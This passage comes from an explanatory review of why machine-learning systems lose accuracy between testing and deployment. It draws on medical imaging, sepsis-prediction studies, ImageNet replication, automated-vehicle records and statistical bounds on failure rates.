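Using similar sources for both groups didn't solve the problem. A model trained on the Spanish data, where all the images came from one region, also did badly elsewhere. A test on outside data can also miss a shortcut that works in both places. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a likely example. Severely ill patients usually lie down for a chest X-ray, with the beam coming from the front, while healthier patients stand, with the beam coming from behind. A model that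 recognizes the position could keep a good score at a new hospital without learning anything about lungs.

### Compliance records as evidence of safety

Data from actual use can also be a poor test of a system if they were collected for another purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses records that companies must give to regulators, with automated driving as its main example. California required companies that tested automated cars on public roads to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, occasions when the automated system stopped driving or the test driver took over. Ranking the companies by disengagements per mile would use these reports for a purpose they weren't collected for.

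But the mix of cases can decide the ranking, as it did for the two testers of the dog-and-cat classifier. Suppose two companies use identical systems that need a human to take over once every 1,000 miles in city centers and once every 10,000 miles on highways. One company does 90% of its driving in city centers and reports 9.1 disengagements per 10,000 miles. The other does 10% there and reports 1.9. The first company looks almost five times worse only because it drives more in city centers.

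More disengagements don't necessarily mean more danger. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements, but may be running the safer test. The reports also left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and California has since changed its rules, so figures from different years may not be comparable. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies.

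Federal crash reports also lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Several reports may describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can find out about crashes. A study of Waymo's driverless cars improved on this by calculating a crash rate over 7.14 million miles and comparing it with a benchmark for human drivers. The result still depends on how well the benchmark matches the roads and conditions where Waymo drives. Waymo was also involved in the study, and outsiders could not have done the same analysis from the public crash reports.

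Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an *evaluation contract* before they interpret compliance records. It would state the ability being evaluated, the amount and conditions of use, how events enter the record, what serves as the comparison, and who controls the data. They haven't tested this proposal, and their paper makes its argument without new measurements, so it can't show how often people misuse such records. Its case against the rankings is still strong, because much of it rests on limits that the agencies acknowledge.

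### When reuse is defensible

Collecting new data for every task would be expensive and sometimes impossible. Shani and colleagues note that large datasets on rare diseases are almost impossible to obtain, and Koch and colleagues add that only a few institutions have access to data such as medical records or self-driving car logs. Sharing datasets lets smaller groups take part in research and lets researchers compare methods on the same cases.

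As with convenience samples, reuse is easier to defend in training data than in a test set. Developers often train a network on ImageNet first and then on a smaller set of chest X-rays or retinal photographs. ImageNet's pictures are very different, but a network can learn from them to recognize edges and curves, which are also useful in medical images.

Reusing a dataset sometimes requires new labels. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2024) cites a set of videos whose makers had labeled people's apparent personality traits. For a new project on explainable models, researchers kept the videos but added transcripts and a new label about job interviews. Egele and colleagues also advise checking a dataset's license and whether its makers have withdrawn it.

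Hidden processing is harder to deal with because users have to know that it happened. Shimron and colleagues ask database owners to describe every processing step. If the description is missing, they advise MRI researchers to look for signs of padding at the edges of the grid, crop the padded areas, and estimate the remaining bias by simulation. Their own study reused a public database safely because they started with raw data and controlled each later step. For X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images in the same way as the images the finished system will receive, then checking which parts of an image the model relies on.

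All of this depends on accurate documentation, which users can't take for granted. Longjohn and colleagues describe a well-known set of customer records from a German bank, which researchers use to test models of credit risk. Its documentation gave the wrong codes or descriptions for eight variables. For example, the code listed for homeowners belonged to renters. An ordinary test can't detect this, because the codes are consistent within the file. But a bank that followed the documentation when it entered its own customers would code every homeowner as a renter. The dataset became public in 1994. In 2019, a statistician, Groemping, released a corrected version after tracking down the original papers.

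## How much performance is lost between development and deployment?

Researchers measure the loss by *external validation*, which tests a finished model on data from a place, time or population not used in its development. They compare the result with the *internal* score, which comes from held-back development data. The external score is usually lower. The drop can be a point or two, or large enough that the model does no better than guessing, though some models score higher on the new data.

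### Medical images from new hospitals

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. The studies reported internal and external scores for 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. Scores fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). The algorithms are now at least five years old, so these percentages may not hold for current products.

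The external datasets were typically smaller than the internal ones, which makes their scores noisier. But noise alone would raise about as many scores as it lowered, so it can't explain why four out of five fell. Some of the decline may come from selective reporting. If a team tries many models and reports the one with the best internal score, chance probably inflated that score a little, and it would tend to fall on any new data, even from the same hospital.

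*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022) pooled results across studies and found a smaller gap. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, was 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones. But the internal figure came from 15 studies and the external figure from only eight, so the comparison is partly between different algorithms.

Sometimes a model scores higher on external data than on internal data. Mehmood, Zubair and colleagues (2026), in *Automated bone marrow cell classification using ensemble learning*, trained a classifier on more than 420,000 images of bone marrow cells, all from one institution. It was right about 96% of the time on internal data. On one of two external collections, its F1 score was 1.00, meaning it made practically no errors. (The F1 score combines the share of cells of a given type that the program finds with the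 share of its answers for that type that are right.) Yu and colleagues advise caution whenever the external score is higher, because the external data may be unrepresentative or may have leaked into training. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes one case from their review in which the external dataset was a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

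### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Most of these tests used stored images. Studying a product that hospitals already use gives a better measurement. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released the first version in 2018. The program gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

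Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

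That drop reflects a change in how sepsis was defined and timed as well as a move to new patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The published figures don't show how much of the gap of 13 to 20 points came from the new patients and how much from the new definition. The Michigan definition is more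 useful for a doctor who wants a warning before noticing the illness.

Results varied widely in tests at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUCs for the first version of Epic's sepsis model that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches the best figure Epic reported.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in live use across 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The AUC at the four systems ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with one just below Epic's range and two above it. The first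 version, which still ran silently in the background, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

On this measure the gap has almost disappeared, but other measures varied greatly between sites. The table shows the results when Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that triggers the alarm | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
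|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Michigan needed a setting of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's setting of 37. The AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how the program ranks patients, not on the scores themselves. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were right than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. This difference in how common sepsis is is another case of label shift, as with the two testers of the dog-and-cat classifier.

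The AUC also leaves out some patients. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. An alarm that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch about 42% of all cases.

Live use may also make the program look more accurate than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. The program's alerts would then affect the labels used to judge its accuracy. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

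Fewer figures exist for other tools in live use. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review, lists two AUCs for another sepsis program, TREWS: 0.97 in internal testing and 0.88 in a study that followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. The review also covers COMPOSER-LLM, which adds predictors from a language model to ordinary patient records. In an early pilot with new patients, COMPOSER-LLM caught 68% to 72% of sepsis cases, and 32% to 36% of its alerts were correct. The review gives no internal score for COMPOSER-LLM, so its performance loss can't be calculated from these figures.

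Accuracy scores don't capture some of the performance lost in deployment. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The program was highly accurate in validation, but clinics that started using it had trouble with image quality, internet connections and fitting it into their work. Testing the program on good photographs that it has already received can't reveal any of these problems.

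### Rebuilding ImageNet

Hospitals differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference caused a loss in performance. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such differences by building a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and from about the same years, and gave online workers nearly the same instructions for picking out those that showed a given object.

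If the new test set had been a perfect copy of the original, every model would have had about the same accuracy on both. With 10,000 pictures, chance alone should move a score by no more than about one percentage point. Instead, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. These models date from 2018 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the dispute over what caused the drop still matters to anyone measuring such a gap.

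Recht and colleagues found that each extra point a model scored on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This was evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old set by trying out new ideas on it for almost ten years, since such tuning should have made later models gain less on the new pictures than on the old ones. They could not rule out that tuning had caused a similar drop in every model's score, but they thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder.

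Recht and colleagues measured a picture's difficulty by its *selection frequency*, the share of workers (at least ten per picture) who agreed that it showed the object. Accuracy depended heavily on how they chose pictures from the same Flickr pool. When they took the ten pictures per class with the highest selection frequency, accuracy was on average 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they accepted any picture that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower. The drop of 11 to 14 points came from a third set, which matched the selection frequencies of the original pictures. All three sets contained correctly labeled pictures that most people recognized.

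*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a fault in the matching used for the third version, even though that version looks like the fairest. The paper explains the fault with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone tosses every coin ten times and keeps the few fair coins that land heads every time. Their records match those of the trick coins, but they will land heads only about half the time in the next ten tosses.

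Ten workers per picture give a similarly noisy reading. ImageNet's builders had already filtered their pictures for clarity, so an original picture that got seven votes out of ten was probably an easy one with bad luck. A picture from the unfiltered Flickr pool with seven votes was more likely a hard one with good luck. Matching the votes therefore pairs easy pictures with harder ones. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the difficulty of the new test set is a mixture:

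$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{original}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of workers who see each picture, each $p$ is a distribution of true selection frequencies, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how those frequencies are spread in the Flickr pool. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, then with ten workers about 29% of the new set is no better filtered than the raw pool. With 40 workers, the share would be 9%.

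Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had come out slightly ahead in the first count. After a statistical correction for the remaining noise, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points. Even 3.6 may be too high, because the calculation doesn't account for some workers accepting pictures more readily than others.

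The two teams agree that harder pictures caused much of the drop, but differ on whether the new test faithfully reproduced the original. Engstrom and colleagues have the better argument, because their new votes matched their theory's prediction. Still, the models lost almost 12 points on pictures that careful researchers had good reason to think equivalent to the originals. A hospital or company comparing its own cases with a developer's test set will rarely have 40 people judge each case.

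### Rankings can survive when scores don't

Every score fell on the new ImageNet test, but the order of the models hardly changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked how general this is. They used more than 3,000 models, from old statistical methods to the neural networks of the time. For each model, they plotted accuracy on data from the same source as its training data against accuracy on data from a different source.

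When models' accuracy on new data was plotted against their accuracy on the original data, the points often lay close to a straight line. Original accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in new accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet, and for 98.4% when models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 had to classify images from 2016 to 2018. More training data or longer training moved a model along the line but seldom off it. Theoretical guarantees do not predict this line, because they only limit the difference between the two accuracies to some measure of how far apart the distributions are, which usually allows almost any pattern.

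The line is straight only on a stretched scale. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution (the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point), the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + v .$$

Recht and colleagues had already shown how such a line could arise. Suppose that every picture has a difficulty $\tau$, every model has a skill $s$, and the model gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

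$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

A new test set changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but not $s$. Eliminating $s$ from the equations for the two test sets gives the straight line, and a more skilled model scores higher than a less skilled one on both sets. With $u = 1$ and $v = -0.35$, for example, the line predicts that an accuracy of 82.9% becomes 72.6% and an accuracy of 56.5% becomes 42.6%. On the real pictures, the models with those old scores got 72.2% and 44.0%.

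The sepsis program shows the same pattern on a small scale. Its second version beat the first at all four health systems, although neither version had a stable score. A test on the wrong mix of cases can therefore be good enough for choosing between two products. To estimate how often the chosen product will fail, the buyer also needs the line relating test scores to scores in the new setting, and finding it requires labeled cases from that setting.

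The explanation assumes that all models find the same cases difficult. If some rely on a feature that others ignore, and that feature changes, their results can stop falling on the line. Miller and colleagues found this with slides of breast cancer tissue, which hospitals stain and scan in different ways. Models that were right on about 95% of slides from the original hospitals were right on between 50% and 95% of slides from a new hospital. The task was to say whether a piece of tissue contained a tumor, so 50% is no better than guessing. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Training on deliberately altered images reduced it substantially but didn't eliminate it.

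Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many irrelevant features. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the right answer. Those details can raise its accuracy on familiar data and lower it once they change. In such cases, the model with the best test score is one of the worst for the new setting. The paper proves a lower limit on the error in the new setting only for simple linear classifiers, so the result shows that the reversal is possible, but not how common it is.

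### When the loss is large, small or reversed

Yu and colleagues found no characteristic of the studies they reviewed that was associated with the performance loss, so their review gives no way to predict the loss from a description of a study. The individual cases are more informative.

Performance tends to drop sharply when a model has learned something that is true only of its original data, as with the COVID-19 network that relied on X-ray markers and the MRI network trained on processed images. Reliance on such features is also hard to detect from outside the model. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that try to predict a model's performance on new data without labels, and found that they failed on datasets where an irrelevant attribute was strongly tied to the correct answer. When the test data were split by category, without such a tie, five of the methods ranked performance reasonably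 well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

A large loss can also come from a different definition of the correct answer, as with the first sepsis program, or from harder cases. The second sepsis program did worst at Michigan and Oregon, where the participating hospitals were large referral centers with complicated patients. Sepsis that starts later in a hospital stay is harder to predict, and fewer than half of the cases at these hospitals began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory. An earlier study of the first version in nine hospitals also concluded that such programs may be most useful where patients are less severely ill, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

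The same reasoning explains many small or reversed gaps. Easy cases raised accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet and probably helped at MetroHealth too. Local adjustment may also have helped the second sepsis program hold up so well. All four health systems had tuned it to their own past patients before switching it on, so Wong and colleagues couldn't measure how it would have performed without tuning.

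Their study is one of the best available, but it covers only nine hospitals, while Epic reported that 731 were using the second version in August 2025. The nine are not a random sample. They belong to health systems with the researchers to run such a study and an interest in publishing it. Published external validations are therefore convenience samples of places, much like the datasets they are meant to check. Yu and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since disappointing results may never reach a journal. Regulators' records don't make up for these limits. Of the 521 AI devices authorized in the United States that Hekler and Buettner discuss, developers had tested 148 prospectively and only 22 in randomized trials.

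A program may look worse at referral centers than it would in an ordinary hospital, but centers with strong data teams may also adjust it better, so the bias could run in either direction. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, warn that models can fail without anyone noticing, especially where nobody has validated them externally. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of the sepsis program.

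## How does ignorance of the deployment distribution limit what a test can prove?

Testers found the losses in the previous section only by testing systems again in new places. A buyer who has to decide before then needs to know what the first test guarantees. This is easiest to calculate in the ideal case, where the tester draws cases at random from the deployment distribution itself. Any departure from that ideal weakens the guarantee, by an amount that depends on what the tester still knows about how the test cases differ from those in deployment.

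### What 3,000 passes show

If a system fails in a share $q$ of its uses and a tester draws $n$ cases independently, the chance that all of them pass is $(1-q)^n$. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, this is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. For any higher failure rate it is smaller. A tester who sees 3,000 passes can therefore declare that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, because this rule clears a worse system no more than one time in 20. Statisticians call such a limit a 95% *confidence bound*. Setting $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ gives the bound for any number of passes:

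$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 95% describes the rule, not the probability that this particular system is good enough. That probability also depends on how many bad systems reach the tester.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) start from this formula in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, as part of their work on software that shuts down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Engineers put the software at Sizewell B, a British power station, through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. By the formula, 5,000 passes support that claim with 99.3% confidence. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.16%, and it takes some 4,700 tests with only one failure to bring it back to 0.1%. Nuclear engineers instead correct the software and start counting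 again from zero, since the corrected program is a different program.

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sets for such a test. The test cases must follow the same distribution as the cases in operation. The runs must be independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The testers must notice every failure. There must be more than 100 tests, and none may fail. Independence is fairly easy to achieve for a reactor's software because it restarts from the same state after every shutdown, and failures are fairly easy to notice because every simulated emergency has one right response. Both conditions are harder to meet for a system that has learned from data.

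Such a system also needs test cases that its developers have never seen. Nessler and colleagues count even what engineers remember about the test cases as a leak, and they reject fixed test sets for certification because nobody could be sure that a set had stayed secret when so much money depended on it. Repeated attempts make a test less reliable even if each attempt uses new cases. Suppose a company submits ten versions of a program, all with a failure rate of 0.1%, and a tester draws 3,000 new cases for each. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one version shows none is 40%.

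Tests aren't independent when cases come in clusters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let an automated car carry out its next planned move. In their made-up log excerpt, the distance to another object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 meters over six consecutive decisions. These decisions are hardly six separate tests, and Salako and Muhammad accept that independence holds only approximately at best. In an extreme case, if 3,000 photographs show 30 animals 100 times each, and a classifier gets either all or none of each animal's pictures right, the tester has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives bounds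 for assessors who aren't sure about independence. These assessors have to state how confident they are that the tests are independent, or that failures tend to cluster or spread out.

Testers can also miss failures. If they overlook half of the mistakes, 3,000 apparent passes show only that the failure rate is at most 0.2%. When a safety monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad also studied logs that record each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that an assessor who tries to allow cautiously for the missing detail can still make a dangerously optimistic claim.

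### The cost of rare failures

Because the bound is about $3/n$, showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out what this means for automated cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

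| Failure rate to show | Failure-free testing required (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 uses | 299 uses |
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 2,995 uses |
| 1 in 10,000 uses | about 30,000 uses |
| 77 injuries per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| 1 failure per 100 million hours | 300 million hours |

Goldman and Tsotsos give the last figure in the left-hand column as the limit for road vehicles. The same 100 cars would need about 340 years to show that they meet it. Measuring a rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, in which about 96 people would die.

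These calculations already assume that the test miles are like the miles in use. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to a system-safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's defense of the calculation. Strigini thinks the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free miles, but says it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Over 12.5 years a company would probably change the software many times, and the roads and customers would change too.

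### When the test never sampled some kinds of case

Suppose that the developer of the dog-and-cat classifier collected every test photograph by day, and that 2% of the photographs at the customer's site come from night-time. All 3,000 test photographs passed. Write $a$ for the share of uses that the test could never have included and $b$ for the bound on the failure rate in the rest. As with the loan applicants whom a lender turned down, the overall failure rate $R$ is a weighted average of a seen and an unseen part. Nothing in the test prevents the classifier from failing on every picture taken at night, so the developer can prove only that

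$$R \;\le\; (1-a)\,b + a .$$

With $a = 2\%$ and $b = 0.1\%$, the provable failure rate is about 2.1%, 21 times the daytime bound. Testing 30,000 daytime photographs lowers it to 2.01%, but testing more of them cannot bring it below 2%.

If the customer tolerates very few failures, even a small unseen share can use up the whole allowance. To prove a total failure rate of 0.1% when the unseen share is 0.05%, the developer has to show a rate of 0.05% on the remaining cases, which takes about 6,000 passes instead of 3,000. If the unseen share is 0.1% or more, no amount of testing on the kinds of case already covered is enough. A customer who can accept a failure rate of 5% has room for a larger unseen share. With an unseen share of 2%, proving that rate takes 97 passes, compared with 59 if the test covered everything.

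Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the same reasoning to election polls, where the unseen cases are the people who don't answer. Unless pollsters make assumptions about these people, a candidate's true support could lie anywhere in a range as wide as the share who don't respond, however many people the pollsters interview. For a poll in the summer of 2024, The New York Times and Siena College tried to reach more than 113,000 people, and 1,532 (about 1.4%) answered. The published margin of error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with about 49 points under Dominitz and Manski's formula, which combines the random error with the largest possible bias.

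Partial knowledge of the unseen cases narrows the range of possible failure rates. If the developer can show that the classifier gets at most a tenth of night pictures wrong, the last term in the formula becomes $0.1\,a$, and the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence falls from 2.1% to 0.3%. The daytime test can't show this, so the developer needs other evidence about night pictures.

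The formula is closely related to a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, the *total variation distance*. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. It also equals the smallest share of cases that somebody would have to swap to turn one mix into the other. "The system gives a wrong answer" is one such event, so its probability can't differ by more than the distance. If the test distribution and the deployment distribution are 2% apart, a failure rate of at most 0.1% in the first is at most 2.1% in the second. (The distance has to cover inputs together with their correct outputs, or a change in what counts as correct would escape it.)

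This limit can be extremely loose, because it is calculated as if every swapped case turned a right answer into a wrong one. Wiesbrock's first tester used 90% cats and measured an error rate of 6%. Cats make up 57% of the German mix, so the distance is 33% and the limit is 39%. The true error rate on that mix is only 9.3%. Replacing a cat with a dog raises the chance of an error by just ten percentage points, but the distance alone doesn't reflect this.

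### When every kind of case was in the test

A tester can often say something different about deployment, namely that it contains nothing the test left out, though the proportions may have changed. The *density ratio* is the number of times more frequent a kind of case is in deployment than in the test data. Let $t_i$ be the share of kind $i$ in the test distribution, $p_i$ its share in deployment and $q_i$ the system's failure rate on it. If no ratio $p_i/t_i$ exceeds $S$, then

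$$R_{\text{use}} = \sum_i p_i q_i = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{t_i}\, t_i q_i \;\le\; S \sum_i t_i q_i = S\,R_{\text{test}} .$$

If no kind of case is more than five times as frequent in use as in the test, 3,000 passes without a failure show that the failure rate in use is at most 0.5%. More testing helps here, since 15,000 passes would lower that limit to 0.1%.

To see where the factor of five comes from, suppose a tester draws 600 cases from each of five hospitals and the system passes all 3,000 tests. The buyer is one of the five hospitals. Its cases make up all of its own use but only a fifth of the test, so only 600 of the passes are relevant to it, and the bound for 600 passes is 0.5%.

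The amount of change matters less than what the tester knows about it. The buyer's hospital made up a fifth of the test, so the total variation distance between test and use is 80%, but the provable failure rate is only 0.5%. In the photograph example, the distance was only 2%, but the provable failure rate was 2.1%. The mix can change drastically without ruining the guarantee if the tester has sampled every part of it, but even a small unsampled part can ruin the guarantee.

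Bishop and Povyakalo work through a case between these two, with five classes of demand. They suppose that the system passes 3,000 tests, divided in the proportions that the engineers expect in operation. The rarest class has an expected share of 0.2%, so it gets only six tests. If the expected proportions are right, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2% of real demands, it is 51 times as frequent as in the test, and the density-ratio formula raises the bound to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six passes can't rule out a failure rate of 39% on that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%.

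Engineers who foresee the problem can fix it with relatively few extra tests. Suppose each of their expected shares could be off by up to ten percentage points. With 300 extra tests of the rare class, the worst bound is only 2.3 times the original one. With 300 extra tests of every class, or 1,500 in total, the original 0.1% bound holds for any error of that size. Engineers who know nothing about the proportions can run 3,000 tests on each of the five classes, which proves 0.1% for every possible mix. This is the worst-class guarantee described in the first section, and the number of tests it requires grows with the number of classes.

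All of this depends on how the tester divides cases into classes. A test with many cats but none at night has a modest density ratio for "cat" and an infinite one for "cat at night". Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each one, though Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. The rule also requires the tester to think of the conditions that matter, including those that have never caused a failure in the laboratory.

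### When failures affect what enters the log

Test data sometimes come from deployment. For example, a company might record some uses of its product and pay people to check the answers. But some uses are more likely to be recorded than others, and if failures are even slightly more or less likely to be recorded than successes, the estimated failure rate can be badly wrong.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the damage. Take a finite number of uses. For each use $j$, let $L_j$ be 1 if it is in the log and 0 otherwise, and let $e_j$ be 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 otherwise. Let $f$ be the share of uses in the log. The error rate in the log is the average of $L_j e_j$ over all uses, divided by $f$. Subtracting the true error rate leaves the covariance of $L$ and $e$, divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two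 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $L$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

$$\bar e_{\text{log}} - \bar e \;=\; \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the log and being wrong, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. The derivation assumes that the log records right and wrong answers correctly, but it assumes nothing about how the uses got into the log, so they need not be a random sample.

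Suppose a company logs 100,000 of 10 million uses, the true error rate is 5%, and the correlation between a use being logged and containing an error is −0.005. Then $f = 0.01$, $\sqrt{(1-f)/f} = 9.95$, and $\sigma = \sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} = 0.218$. The product of the correlation, the square root and $\sigma$ is −1.08 percentage points, so the log shows an error rate of 3.9%. The usual formula for a random sample of 100,000 gives a margin of about 0.1 point. The company would therefore report an error rate between 3.8% and 4.0%, far below the true rate of 5%.

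In this example, a correlation of only −0.005 means that a use had a 1.01% chance of being logged if the answer was right and a 0.78% chance if it was wrong. That could happen if some users get annoyed by a wrong answer and close the program before it saves the record.

Collecting more data in the same way would make the report more misleading. As long as the ratio between the two chances stays the same, the figure in the log will stay at 3.9% while the stated margin of error shrinks. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

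Random selection prevents the problem by keeping the correlation close to zero. In a population of $N$ uses it is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.0003 for 10 million. The example's correlation is 16 times as large, and the error is therefore 16 times the typical error of a random sample of the same size. The same accuracy would take only about 400 randomly chosen uses:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{0.000025} \approx 404 .$$

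Survey statisticians usually report a different effective sample size. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that theirs reflects only the precision lost through uneven weights and leaves out selection bias.

For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng used a large survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as informative as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people and found a correlation of about −0.003 among confirmed voters. Using all respondents, Chooi also estimated the effective sample size for Trump's vote in each state. It was barely larger in Texas (19, from 4,222 respondents)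 than in Wyoming (17, from 88).

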